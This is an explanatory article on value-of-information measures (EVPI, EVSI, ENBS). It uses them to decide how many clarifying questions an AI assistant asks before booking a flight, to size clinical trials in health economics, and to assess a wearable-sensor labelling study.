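# How much to ask people about their preferences before an AI system acts

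## Asking or acting, and how to price an answer

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking questions or showing choices. An AI system that books travel, edits documents or writes code for someone usually starts with incomplete information about what that person wants. It can act on its best guess or first send the user a query, such as a clarifying question about the task, a comparison of two options or a request for a label. Every query takes some of the user's time, and every wrong guess leaves the user worse off in some way, for example with a ticket they did not want. To decide how much to ask, a system must estimate what an answer is worth before receiving it.

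Decision theorists developed such an estimate in the 1960s and called it the value of information. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017), in *Value of Information*, credit Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer with first setting out the concepts in detail, in 1961. Goda (2018), in *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information*, credits Ronald Howard, whose paper on the subject appeared in 1966. Health economists adopted the measures in the late 1990s, largely through the work of Karl Claxton at the University of York, because a health service has to choose a treatment on incomplete evidence and can pay for another clinical trial first. An AI assistant faces the same kind of choice when it knows only part of what its user wants and can ask another question before acting.

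### A booking with two possible travellers

Suppose an assistant must book one of two flights. Flight A is cheap but has one stop, and Flight B is direct but expensive. Based on past requests, the assistant starts with a probability of 0.6 that this user cares mainly about price and 0.4 that the user cares mainly about time. These probabilities are its prior. The table gives the value of each booking to each kind of traveller, in arbitrary units.

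| | Cares about price (0.6) | Cares about time (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Flight B | 3 | 9 | 5.4 |

If the assistant has to act at once, it should book flight A, which has an expected value of 6.0. The two flights tie when the probability of "price" is 0.5625, and the prior is only just above that, so fairly weak evidence can change the booking.

### Four measures

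The expected value of perfect information, or EVPI, is the expected gain from learning everything relevant before choosing. Write $v(d,\theta)$ for the value of action $d$ when the truth about the user is $\theta$, and $E$ for an average over the system's probabilities. Then, in the form Goda uses,

$$\text{EVPI} = E_\theta\Big[\max_d v(d,\theta)\Big] - \max_d E_\theta\big[v(d,\theta)\big].$$

The two terms differ only in the order of choosing and averaging. In the right-hand term, the system picks one action for all the users it might be facing, while in the left-hand term it first learns which user it has. A system that knew its user would book A for the price-minded traveller and B for the time-minded one, getting 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6 on average. Acting now gives 6.0, so the EVPI is 3.6.

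An assistant that books A without asking is wrong with probability 0.4, and being wrong loses 9, the difference in value between B and A for a traveller in a hurry. Multiplying the two gives 3.6 again. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care*, a guide for developers of medical tests, explains EVPI this way, as the chance of a wrong decision combined with its consequences. An answer can at most remove all doubt, so no question can be worth more than the EVPI. If the burden of a question on the user exceeds 3.6, the assistant can drop it without considering how reliable the reply would be.

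Most requests leave several things open at once, and a question usually bears on only one of them. The expected value of partial perfect information, or EVPPI, is the expected gain from learning one unknown $\phi$ exactly while the rest stay uncertain:

$$\text{EVPPI}(\phi) = E_\phi\Big[\max_d E_{\theta\mid\phi}\big[v(d,\theta)\big]\Big] - \max_d E_\theta\big[v(d,\theta)\big].$$

Suppose that in the flight problem the user has an even chance of belonging to the frequent-flyer scheme of the airline that flies B, regardless of taste. Membership adds 1 to the value of B, and non-membership subtracts 1, so B is still worth 5.4 on average. If the assistant learns that the user is a member, B rises to 6.4 and the assistant switches to it, for a gain of 0.4. If the user is not a member, the assistant books A as before. The EVPPI of membership is therefore half of 0.4, or 0.2, compared with 3.6 for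 the unknown of price or time. If each question reduces the value to the user by 0.5, asking about the scheme is not worthwhile even when the reply is certain to be true.

The two EVPPIs add up to 3.8, which is more than the EVPI of 3.6 for both unknowns together, because membership can no longer change the booking once the assistant knows whether the user cares about price or time. So the value of a list of questions is not, in general, the sum of their separate values. The rest of the example leaves the scheme out.

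People do not answer perfectly. They hurry, misread the question, or say "cheap" when they mean "not absurdly expensive". The expected value of sample information, or EVSI, is the expected gain from a particular imperfect source, be it one trial of a given size or one question with a fallible answer. With $y$ for the reply,

$$\text{EVSI}(y) = E_y\Big[\max_d E_{\theta\mid y}\big[v(d,\theta)\big]\Big] - \max_d E_\theta\big[v(d,\theta)\big].$$

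To compute it, the system needs a response model, an assumption about how a person with given preferences answers. For example, the assistant could ask "price or time?" and assume that either kind of user answers correctly 80% of the time. The calculation then has three steps.

1. The user says "price" with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, and "time" with probability 0.44.
2. After "price", Bayes' rule raises the probability that price matters from 0.6 to 0.48/0.56, about 0.86. The assistant books A, now worth 8.57. After "time", the probability falls to 0.12/0.44, about 0.27, and the assistant books B, worth 7.36 against 2.73 for A. These updated probabilities are the posterior.
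3. Weighting the two outcomes by how often they occur gives 0.56 × 8.57 + 0.44 × 7.36 = 8.04.

Acting now gives 6.0, so the EVSI is 2.04, which is an expected gain of 2.88 minus an expected loss of 0.84. In 32% of cases, a correct reply moves a time-minded user from A to B, for a gain of 9. In 12% of cases, a mistaken reply moves a price-minded user from A to B, for a loss of 7.

The last measure, the expected net benefit of sampling, or ENBS, subtracts the cost of getting the information:

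$$\text{ENBS}(y) = \text{EVSI}(y) - C(y).$$

At a cost of 0.5, the flight question has an ENBS of 1.54, so the assistant should ask it. This result depends on the response model, because if users answered correctly only 60% of the time, the question would be worth 0.48, just under its cost.

Subtracting the cost of asking from the value of an answer makes sense only if both are on the same scale. Claxton's doctoral thesis, *The Value of Clinical Information* (1996), found that valuing clinical information requires putting an explicit sum of money on health. An assistant needs a similar exchange rate between a minute of the user's attention and a better booking, and someone has to supply it. The cost should also include waiting, since a fare may rise overnight while the assistant waits for a reply. *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence*, which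 values a possible trial of a bladder test, likewise counts the delay to the eventual recommendation as a cost of research alongside the money.

Claxton used the measures as two successive tests for proposed research. The first compares the cost of the research with the EVPI and doesn't require details of the study's design. A proposal that passes must then show a positive net benefit at its best size. The same order suits an assistant, because the EVPI is quick to work out and rules out many questions before the system has to model any replies. The assistant can also use the net benefit to rank the remaining questions. *Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective* compares 24 possible designs for a trial of a weight-maintenance programme, and an assistant could compare several wordings of a question in the same way.

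### The value of asking again

Suppose the assistant considers asking a second question of the same kind. The reply is again right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of earlier errors, so a user who misread the first question is no more likely to misread the second.

If the user has already said "price", the assistant is about 86% sure that price matters. A second answer of "price" would raise that to 96%. An answer of "time" would cancel the first answer and return the probability to 60%, where A is still the better booking. The assistant would book A after either answer, so asking again has no value.

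If the user has said "time" instead, the assistant plans to book B, and a second "time" would confirm that plan. A reply of "price" would again return the probability to 0.6, and this time the assistant would switch from B to A. But at 0.6 the advantage of A is only 0.6 units, and the chance of this reply is 36%, so the expected gain from asking again is about 0.22 units, less than the burden of asking.

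The next table lists these values alongside the expected information gain, which is how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

| Question | Probability of "price" beforehand | Expected information gain (bits) | EVSI | ENBS at cost 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 0.60 | 0.27 | 2.04 | 1.54 |
| Repeat after "price" | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0 | −0.50 |
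| Repeat after "time" | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.22 | −0.28 |

Repeating the question after the answer "price" would tell the assistant more about its user but wouldn't help it book the flight. Repeating it after "time" removes nearly as much uncertainty as asking it the first time, but is only about a tenth as valuable. A system that chose questions only by how many bits of uncertainty they remove would rate the first question and this repeat as almost equally good.

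A question can be worthless even when there is more to learn. After the user answers "price", there is still a one-in-seven chance that they care about time and will get the wrong flight. The EVPI is still 1.29, which clears Claxton's EVPI hurdle when asking has a cost of 0.5. But a reply with 80% accuracy is too weak to overturn the answer the assistant already has. A reply with 95% accuracy would be worth 0.92, which is more than the cost of asking, so the assistant should ask.

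An assistant that follows a one-step rule values the next question as if it were the last, so it asks once and then books. This rule can make it stop too early. An assistant that allowed for up to two more questions after "time" would expect a net gain of 0.28, after subtracting the penalty for asking them.

Claxton made the same point about medical tests in a thesis. Doctors usually judge a diagnostic test by its accuracy, but Claxton argued that information has value only to the extent that it changes later decisions. In one example, treatment raises the utility of a sick patient from 2 to 6 and lowers that of a healthy one from 10 to 8. Ignoring money, the doctor should treat once the probability of disease passes one third. The test detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 20% of healthy people. For a patient with a 2% risk of disease, a positive result raises the risk to about 8%, and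 the doctor still should not treat. The same test is worth a good deal to a patient whose risk is close to one third.

### Stakes, and the trouble with fixed thresholds

A simpler policy is to ask whenever the system's confidence in its best guess is below some fixed level, say 90%. In the flight problem, this policy fails once the user has said "price". The assistant is then 86% sure, so it asks another question, and the user loses 0.5 even though the reply cannot change the booking.

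A confidence threshold can also make the assistant ask too little when one of the possible mistakes is very bad. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that the user cares about price, but there is a 5% chance that the user is travelling to a funeral and would miss it on flight A, an outcome valued at −100. Flight A still has the higher expected value, at 4.5 against 3.3 for the direct flight, and with a 90% threshold the assistant would book it without asking. But the EVPI is now 0.05 × 109, or 5.45, well above the 3.6 of the original problem, and the same question with 80% accuracy is worth 3.03. If the user answers "time", the probability of a funeral rises only to about 17%, but the assistant should book the direct flight even though the user probably still cares more about price.

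Small stakes have the opposite effect. Dividing every value in the original table by ten leaves the assistant exactly as unsure as before, at 0.6 against 0.4, but reduces the EVPI to 0.36, so no question is worth asking if asking it subtracts 0.5 from the value of the outcome.

Health economists also objected to a fixed threshold, statistical significance. The traditional method sets the size of a clinical trial using the smallest improvement the investigators want to detect, the significance level, the chance of detecting a true effect, and the variability of patients. It leaves out the trial's cost and the value of its result. Claxton concluded in a thesis that the method implicitly puts an infinite value on information. Claxton and Posnett (1996), in *An economic approach to clinical trial design and research priority‐setting*, add that it can lead to unbounded or arbitrary sample sizes.

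Claxton extended the argument in 1999 to the choice of treatment itself, in a paper called *The Irrelevance of Inference*. The blog post *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* (2020) sets out the reasoning. The quantity of interest is the incremental net benefit of a new treatment over an old one,

$$\text{INB} = K\Delta_e - \Delta_c,$$

where $\Delta_e$ is the average extra health the treatment brings, $\Delta_c$ its average extra cost, and $K$ the amount the health service will pay for one unit of health. Suppose a new drug adds a tenth of a year of healthy life, costs £1,000 more, and the service pays £20,000 per healthy year. The best estimate of the net benefit is £1,000. A significance test might fail to rule out zero, and a health service that kept the old drug for this reason would expect to lose £1,000 per patient. It has to use one drug or the other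 in the meantime, and the label "current practice" does not make the old one a safer bet. On this view the service should choose on the average.

Uncertainty matters in a separate decision, whether more evidence is worth gathering. An assistant can split its problem in the same way. It can use its best guess to choose what it would do if it acted now, and use the value of information to decide whether to act now.

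NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the National Health Service, recommended value-of-information analysis in its 2008 methods guide and kept the recommendation in 2013, according to *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions*, the University of York's own account of the influence of this research. A task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, published a good-practice report, *Value of Information Analytical Methods*, in 2020. Such guidance has to address simulation, because the averages in a clinical model with dozens of uncertain inputs, unlike those in the flight example, have no simple closed form.

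### When the question costs nothing

If a question is free, asking it can never lower the expected value of an ideal reasoner's eventual choice. The teaching slides *Sequential Decisions* present this as a basic theorem of expected utility theory: postponing a decision to see the result of a free experiment is strictly better if the result might change the decision, and makes no difference if it cannot.

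Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a geometric reason. If we plot the expected value of each flight against the probability $p$ that the user cares about price, flight A gives the line $10p$ and flight B the line $9 - 6p$. The assistant always takes the flight with the higher expected value, so the value it can expect follows whichever line is higher. This forms a V with its lowest point at $p = 0.5625$, where the lines cross.

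A reply moves the assistant from its prior to one of two posteriors, whose probability-weighted average is the prior: 0.56 × 0.857 + 0.44 × 0.273 = 0.6. On a curve that bends upward, the average height of two points is never below the height of the curve between them. The opening question leads to posteriors on opposite arms of the V, and its value of 2.04 is the vertical gap at 0.6 between the curve and the straight line joining those two points. After the answer "price", asking again leads to 0.96 or 0.6. Both lie on the line for flight A, so there is no gap and the repeated question is worth nothing.

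The theorem is about averages, so asking can still hurt in a single case, even when the question takes no time or effort. The 12% of users who care about price but give the wrong answer end up on the expensive flight, and would have done better if the assistant hadn't asked. The theorem also assumes that the assistant's probabilities are correct. If the assistant puts the chance of a correct reply at 80%, but users misunderstand the question more than half the time, asking even an effortless question can make results worse on average.

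## How health economists compute the value of a clinical trial

A clinical trial can have thousands of possible results, so health economists usually estimate its value by simulation. But one common case has an exact formula.

### Two treatments with a normal difference

Suppose a health service must choose between two treatments, and its uncertainty about the difference in their net benefit follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Then

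$$\text{EVPI} = s\,\big[f(z) - z\,(1 - F(z))\big], \qquad z = |m|/s,$$

where $f(z)$ is the height of the standard normal curve at $z$ and $F(z)$ is the share of the curve lying to the left of $z$.

As in the flight example, the EVPI is the expected loss from a wrong choice. If $m$ is positive, the service picks the first treatment and loses only when the true difference is negative. The expression in brackets is the average of these losses over the bell curve, in units of $s$.

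The number $z$ is the distance between the best estimate and a tie, in standard deviations. The EVPI is 0.40$s$ at a tie, 0.083$s$ at one standard deviation, and 0.0085$s$ at two, so information loses nearly all its value once the service is fairly sure which treatment is better. In *voi for Value of Information calculation*, a guide to a free software package, Jackson (2024) gives an example with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √5. Here $z$ is 0.45 and the EVPI is 0.480. A simulation with 10,000 draws gave 0.476.

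The same formula gives the EVSI of a trial if $s$ stands for how far the trial is likely to move the estimate. In Jackson's example, the health effect of the new treatment has a prior mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and individual patients also vary with a standard deviation of 1. The prior therefore carries as much information as data on one patient, and a trial with $n$ patients moves the estimate with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n/(n+1)}$. Most of the value comes from the first few patients. A trial with one patient is worth 0.025, a trial with ten is worth 0.072, and a trial with an unlimited number would be worth 0.083, which is the EVPPI of the health effect.

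Some applied studies assume that the difference in net benefit is normally distributed. *Cost-effectiveness of a cardiac output-guided haemodynamic therapy algorithm in high-risk patients*, an evaluation of a way of managing patients during major abdominal surgery, made this assumption to calculate an EVPI for the National Health Service. But many models multiply uncertain inputs together or follow patients through several stages of illness, which can make the distribution far from normal.

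### A chemotherapy trial

*Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice* (Heath, Kunst and colleagues, 2019) compares ways of computing EVSI on models of chemotherapy, chronic pain and bowel cancer screening. The chemotherapy model, the simplest to follow, compares a standard drug costing £110 per patient with a new one costing £420. Both work equally well against the cancer, but the new drug is meant to cause fewer side effects.

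A patient with side effects starts in home care. Each day the patient may recover, stay at home or go into hospital, and a patient in hospital may recover or die. The model tracks these changes for 15 days and adds up the costs of care and the patient's quality of life. Health economists measure health in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, where one QALY is a year in full health. Heath and colleagues value each QALY at £30,000 and subtract the costs to get a drug's net monetary benefit. The new drug costs £310 more, so its savings on care and its health gains must together be worth at least that much. If it saved nothing on care, it would need to add about 0.01 QALYs per patient, or just under four days of full health.

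Heath and Baio (2017), in *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information using Efficient Nested Monte Carlo*, give the model 14 uncertain inputs. These inputs include the chance of side effects on each drug, the daily chances of recovery, hospital care and death, and the costs and quality of life in each state. Each input has a probability distribution based on earlier data or expert opinion.

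The proposed trial would give each drug to 150 patients. It would mainly measure how many patients in each group have side effects, but would also record how many go to hospital, how many die and how long the others take to recover. These results would inform six of the model's inputs. The trial wouldn't directly measure costs or quality of life, but Heath and Baio found that knowing those six inputs exactly would remove 90% of the uncertainty in the model, so the upper limit on the trial's value is high.

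### Simulating trials that nobody has run

The standard method, nested Monte Carlo, computes the EVSI by running imaginary trials.

1. Draw a value for every uncertain input from its prior, and treat these values as the truth for now.
2. Simulate the results that 150 patients per group would produce if those values were true.
3. Set the drawn values aside, and update the prior using only the simulated results.
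4. Draw many sets of inputs from the posterior, run the model on each set, and average the net benefit of each drug. Choose the drug with the higher average.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for many simulated trials, and average the net benefit of the chosen drugs. Subtract the expected net benefit of the drug the service would choose today.

A later version of the model, in Jackson's guide, gives numbers for one such pass. The standard drug causes side effects in about 47% of patients, and the best guess is that the new drug multiplies the odds of side effects by 0.54. Suppose step 1 draws a rate of 50% for the standard drug and an odds ratio of 0.7, meaning the new drug improves on it less than expected. Step 2 might then produce 76 patients with side effects on the standard drug and 64 on the new one. From these numbers, an analyst would raise the estimated odds ratio from 0.54 to about 0.7. In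 step 4, the analyst works out whether the new drug is still worth its price.

The fresh draw in step 1 is essential because an analyst who simulated every trial from the best guess would get results that mostly confirmed that guess, and would undervalue the trial. Heath, Strong and colleagues (2021), in *Simulating Study Data to Support Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations*, add that the simulated data should have the same defects as real data, such as gaps left by patients who drop out.

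This method is slow because it runs one simulation inside another. With 1,000 simulated trials and 1,000 posterior draws for each, the model has to run a million times. To get a precise benchmark for the chemotherapy trial, Heath and colleagues used 100,000 of each, and the resulting ten billion runs took 42 days of processor time. Step 3 is also slow, because the posterior rarely has a simple formula and the computer has to approximate it again for every simulated trial. An analyst who wants to compare five sample sizes has to repeat the whole process for each one.

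### Four ways to avoid the inner loop

The only purpose of steps 3 and 4 is to find the expected net benefit of each drug after a given trial result. Four other methods estimate this faster. They all start from a table that analysts have usually already produced, in which each row holds one draw of the inputs and the net benefit of each treatment under those inputs. *Computing the Expected Value of Sample Information Efficiently* (Kunst, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) describes the steps of each method and the conditions under which it fails.

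**Regression on simulated summaries.** Mark Strong and colleagues simulate one trial for each row of the table and reduce it to a few summary numbers, such as the count of side effects in each group. Without rerunning the model, they then fit a flexible curve that predicts the difference in net benefit from these numbers. Rows with similar trial results have different true inputs, and the curve gives the average difference across those rows, which is what the service would expect after seeing such a result.

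This works only if the summary keeps everything in the data that is relevant to the choice. In the chronic pain model, where patients report their quality of life on a questionnaire, the ordinary mean and variance of the answers gave a wrong EVSI, and Heath and colleagues had to use geometric means. The curve must also fit well, which Kunst and colleagues warn becomes hard when a study measures more than five or six outcomes. The chemotherapy trial has six, and finding a good curve for it took some effort.

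Nicolas Menzies uses importance sampling. His method also simulates a trial for each row, but then weights every other row by how probable that trial's results would be under the row's inputs. If 76 of 150 patients have side effects, rows with a side-effect rate near 50% get large weights and rows with a rate of 30% get almost none. The weighted average of net benefit across the rows estimates the expected net benefit after the trial.

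The analyst must be able to write the probability of the data as a formula, and must already have an accurate EVPPI calculation, which supplies the net benefits that the method averages. The number of outcomes matters little. The method works poorly for large trials, because their data fit only a very narrow range of inputs, so nearly every row gets a weight close to zero. In the bowel cancer model, it gave a wrong answer for a study of 1,500 people.

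**Gaussian approximation.** Hawre Jalal and Fernando Alarid-Escudero fit a curve that predicts net benefit from the inputs themselves. A trial never reveals an input exactly, so the estimate after a trial varies less than the input does. The method imitates this by pulling every drawn value of an input towards the mean, so that its distance from the mean shrinks by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+n_0}}.$$

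Here $n$ is the size of the trial and $n_0$ is the prior effective sample size, the number of patients whose data would be as informative as the prior. Jackson's prior for the side-effect rate on the standard drug has an effective sample size of 113 patients. With 150 new patients on that drug, the factor is 0.76, so each draw moves about a quarter of the way to the mean. The curve then gives the net benefit at the new values.

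Heath et al. and Kunst et al. print this factor without the square root, but the derivation in *Estimating the EVSI with Gaussian Approximations and Spline-Based Series Methods* (Li, Jalal and Heath, 2024) includes it. In the normal example above, leaving out the root would reduce the calculated value of a one-patient trial from 0.025 to 0.004.

Once the analyst knows $n_0$, trying another sample size takes almost no extra work. For some standard distributions, $n_0$ follows directly from the prior. Otherwise the analyst has to estimate it, sometimes with a smaller nested simulation. *A Nonparametric Approach for Estimating the Effective Sample Size in Gaussian Approximation* (2024) uses regression instead, which takes less computation. The method can be inaccurate when $n_0$ is small, and it has the same difficulty fitting a curve to many variables.

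In moment matching, Anna Heath and colleagues keep the nested simulation but run it for only 30 to 50 simulated trials instead of thousands. They use these trials to estimate the average variance that remains in the difference in net benefit after the trial. Subtracting this from the variance before the trial gives the variance of the expected difference across possible trial results. The analyst then takes the EVPPI calculation's values, which show how the expected difference would vary if the trial revealed its inputs exactly, and shrinks their spread to match that variance.

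Heath and Baio give a small example with ten draws and three simulated trials. The difference in net benefit has a mean of −4.5 and a variance of 722. After a simulated trial, the variance averages 406, so the trial accounts for 316. Knowing the exact cure rate of one treatment, which is the input the trial measures, would account for 391. The method therefore multiplies each value's distance from the mean by √(316/391), or 0.90. Four of the ten rescaled values are positive, so four of the ten imagined results would lead the service to switch treatments. The average gain over all ten is 4.6.

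Moment matching can handle many outcomes, but it needs software for Bayesian updating and must rerun the model for every simulated trial, which takes a long time if the model is slow. Kunst and colleagues warn against using it for studies with fewer than ten participants. They also advise that the inputs under study should account for at least 40% of the EVPI, because the method subtracts one estimated variance from another, and estimation error can hide a small difference. In Jackson's normal example, the health effect accounts for only 17% of the EVPI. For a study of 10,000 people, moment matching gave an EVSI of 0.051, while the exact formula gives 0.083.

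*Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of the expected value of sample information* (2019) describes another shortcut, which keeps both loops but varies the number of inner draws, so that most of the simulated trials need only a few.

### How closely the methods agreed

Heath and colleagues, who included developers of all four methods, ran them on the three models. The table gives computing times in minutes.

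| Model | Nested Monte Carlo | Regression | Importance sampling | Gaussian approximation | Moment matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | 60,480 | 6.45 | 4.45 | 7.47 | 1.48 |
| Chronic pain | 223,200 | 12.05 | 86 | 22.27 | 2.46 |
| Bowel cancer screening | not attempted | 27.24 | 91 | 7.17 | 492 |

Which method is fastest depends on the model. Moment matching was fastest on the first two models, which run quickly, and slowest on the third, a slow model that it had to run 250,000 times. The times for importance sampling understate how long it takes on the full table of draws, because Heath and colleagues used only part of the table. On the chemotherapy model they used 20,000 of the 100,000 rows, and using all of them would have taken more than two hours.

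All four estimates for the chemotherapy trial came close to the nested result. Heath and colleagues repeated each calculation 200 times to see how much the estimates varied. Only the range for moment matching contained the nested value, but its estimates also varied a good deal more than the others, so this is weak evidence that it was the most accurate. In the chronic pain model, the ranges for moment matching and importance sampling contained the nested value at all five sample sizes, and the regression estimates varied least. The four methods broadly agreed on bowel cancer, except that importance sampling failed at 1,500 people, but there was no nested result to check them against.

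The comparison is good evidence that an analyst who checks the assumptions can replace weeks of computing with minutes. But small errors can still change the verdict on a marginal trial, because an error of £5 per patient adds up to nearly £2 million when the decision affects 388,000 patients.

### When net benefit is not a straight line

Another weakness of the Gaussian approximation is that it calculates net benefit at the average value of an input. If net benefit is not a linear function of that input, the result differs from the average net benefit. Li and colleagues set out to correct this error.

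In one of their test cases, the difference in net benefit between two treatments is $-1000 + 5000\theta^2$, and the prior for $\theta$ has a mean of 0 and carries as much information as data from five patients. Suppose that after a trial with five more patients, the estimate of $\theta$ is 0.4. Putting 0.4 into the formula gives −200, so the service would reject the new treatment. But $\theta$ still has a variance of 0.1 after the trial, which adds 5000 × 0.1 = 500. The expected difference is therefore +300, and the service should adopt the new treatment.

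The correction adds the missing amount. If $g$ is the curve for net benefit and $X$ is the trial's data,

$$E[g(\theta)\mid X] \approx g\big(E[\theta\mid X]\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}(\theta\mid X)\; g''\big(E[\theta\mid X]\big).$$

The second derivative $g''$ measures how sharply the curve bends, and the analyst can calculate it from the fitted curve. The analyst computes the remaining variance from the Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely one can estimate an input from a given kind of data.

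Li and colleagues tested the corrected Gaussian approximation on four artificial problems with known answers. Every method was accurate on the straight-line problem. On the three curved problems, the original approximation greatly overestimated the EVSI, while the corrected version matched the exact answer each time. Regression on simulated summaries also overestimated the EVSI in the two problems with the sharpest bends. On a more realistic model with several disease states, the corrected method agreed well with nested simulation for studies with more than 30 participants. Regression was more accurate for smaller studies, because the correction relies on approximations that need a reasonable amount of data. The corrected method keeps the original's main advantage, that one calculation serves for all sample sizes.

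### Choosing the size of the trial

An EVSI per patient is usually small next to the cost of a trial. But the result of a trial guides the treatment of everyone who gets the disease while the choice of drug remains open, so the analyst multiplies the EVSI by the number of those patients:

$$\text{ENBS}(n) = N \times \text{EVSI}(n) - (c_0 + c_1 n),$$

where $N$ is the number of future patients, $c_0$ the cost of setting up the trial and $c_1$ the cost of each further participant, or of each pair when $n$ counts the patients in one group. Patients in later years count for less in $N$, because health economists discount future benefits.

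*Plots of Value of Information measures* (Jackson, 2024) applies this to the later version of the chemotherapy model, which follows patients for fifty years instead of 15 days, according to R Documentation's *Chemotherapy cost-effectiveness model*. Jackson values the trial only for what it reveals about the odds ratio of side effects. At £20,000 per QALY, the EVPI is £369 per patient. The decision affects 46,000 patients a year for ten years, or about 388,000 patients after discounting at 3.5% a year. Setting up the trial costs around £7.5 million, and each pair of participants, one on each drug, costs around £35,000. The ENBS values in the table are Jackson's, and the other columns follow from these figures.

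| Patients per group | EVSI per patient (£) | Value to all patients (£ million) | Cost of trial (£ million) | ENBS (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 148 | 57.4 | 9.3 | 48.2 |
| 150 | 219 | 84.9 | 12.8 | 72.1 |
| 250 | 249 | 96.5 | 16.3 | 80.2 |
| 450 | 277 | 107.3 | 23.3 | 84.1 |

A trial with 150 patients per group, the size that Heath and colleagues considered, is well worth its cost, but a larger one is better. Each extra pair of participants adds less value than the one before, and the best size is about 450 per group, where the next pair would only just repay its cost. Any size from 250 to 750 per group comes within 5% of the best result. Jackson suggests that a funder might reasonably choose the cheapest trial in that range, since the costs, the number of patients and the EVSI are all uncertain. Going from 450 to 250 per group saves £7 million and lowers the expected net benefit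 by just under £4 million.

The number of future patients matters as much as the quality of the trial. At the same costs, no trial of the sizes Jackson lists would pay for itself with fewer than about 57,000 patients after discounting. If the service will pay £50,000 per QALY, the best trial has an ENBS of only £0.4 million. Each QALY is worth more at that price, but the service is much surer which drug to buy, so the trial is less likely to change its choice.

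*Pharmacist-led management of chronic pain in primary care*, a pilot trial that used EVSI to plan a larger one, also subtracted from the larger trial's value the health that control-group patients would lose if the new service worked. For drugs whose trials are still running, Vervaart's *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* gives a method for working out whether a health service should decide now or wait for longer follow-up.

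If the analyst doesn't multiply the value per patient by the number of future patients, the best study becomes tiny. To illustrate this with the chronic pain model, Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio (2018), in *Estimating the Expected Value of Sample Information across Different Sample Sizes*, compared the value to a single patient with the whole cost of a questionnaire about quality of life. Offering £5 for a reply would raise the response rate from 68.7% to 75.7% and the cost per person from £4.64 to £9.35. The extra replies were not worth their cost, so the best plan was to send 27 questionnaires without the payment. Moment matching took 331 seconds to find this plan, and the nested simulations they ran as a check took about 311 days.

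### From trials to questions

An assistant can use the same calculation to decide how many questions to ask. The trial becomes a batch of questions, the future patients become the decisions the answers will guide, and the cost of the trial becomes the time the person spends answering.

In the flight example, suppose the assistant can send the traveller a short questionnaire. Each question tests in a different way whether price or time matters more. The questions have the same accuracy and cost as before, and their errors are independent. The table compares one booking with ten bookings for the same traveller, whose preference doesn't change.

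| Questions | EVSI per booking | ENBS, one booking | ENBS, ten bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.04 | 1.54 | 19.9 |
| 3 | 2.79 | 1.29 | 26.4 |
| 5 | 3.15 | 0.65 | 29.0 |
| 7 | 3.34 | −0.16 | 29.9 |
| 9 | 3.45 | −1.05 | 30.0 |
| 11 | 3.51 | −1.99 | 29.6 |

For one booking, the assistant should ask one question. For ten bookings, the best number is nine, but asking fewer loses little of the benefit, as with the chemotherapy trial. Five questions give 97% of the benefit and take little more than half as much of the traveller's time. If the traveller's tastes change, later bookings should count for less, as later patients do.

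## Why these estimates go wrong, with a wearable-sensor study as the example

A value-of-information calculation can lead to a bad decision even when the arithmetic is correct, because it takes the options, costs and probabilities as given. *HB-PVI* (Olayinka, 2026) used EVSI to decide how many labelled examples to request from each wearer of an activity sensor. At the main cost setting, the calculated number was zero for every wearer.

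The data come from 47 people who carried smartphones on the wrist and in a pocket during everyday activities. A model trained only on other people's data recognised each wearer's activities with an average F1 score of 0.904. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses activities or reports false ones. The system could then request labels for up to ten one-minute stretches of the wearer's own data and use them to personalise the model in one of four ways, including adding a small "adapter" to the network or retraining its last layer.

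Olayinka measured all benefits and penalties in F1. The program deducted 0.001 for each label and 0.0005 for personalising, plus another 0.01 if personalising made that wearer's results worse. The system could personalise only if it estimated at least a 90% chance of a gain above 0.01 and at most a 10% chance of a loss. Before requesting each label, the program estimated the label's EVSI from 256 simulated outcomes, and it requested the label only if the EVSI exceeded the 0.001 deduction.

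The expected value of sample information (EVSI) was exactly zero in all 470 decisions, ten for each wearer. Olayinka then tried 216 combinations of costs and minimum gains for each of the 47 wearers, a total of 10,152 decisions. The EVSI was positive in 72 of them, all for the same wearer.

No possible reply would have changed the action, as with the flight assistant's repeated question after "price". Olayinka's explanation is that the general model was already good, so a label gave little information about which kind of personalisation would help. Ten labels and an adapter raised the average F1 by only 0.002. The 90% rule probably mattered too. Depending on the method, between none and about a fifth of wearers gained more than 0.01 from ten labels, so a single label would have had to make an unlikely gain nearly certain. The 72 exceptions all come from one person, one for each combination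 of costs, with the minimum gain set to zero. Raising the minimum to 0.005 removed them all.

Even without the rule, giving every wearer an adapter would not have been a good policy at the main costs. After ten labels, the adapter made 13 of the 47 wearers worse off, and the penalties and the cost of personalising together exceeded the average gain by 0.0013, before counting the cost of labels. This conclusion is less certain when labels cost less. Giving every wearer an adapter would have beaten the EVSI policy in 17 of the 216 settings, 14 of which set the label cost to zero.

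Olayinka estimated the value of only the next label, not of several together, so a batch of ten could still have had value despite the zeros. But the estimates were zero at ten points in each wearer's sequence, which is some evidence that the labels were not gradually leading to a change of action.

### Picking the best of several noisy estimates

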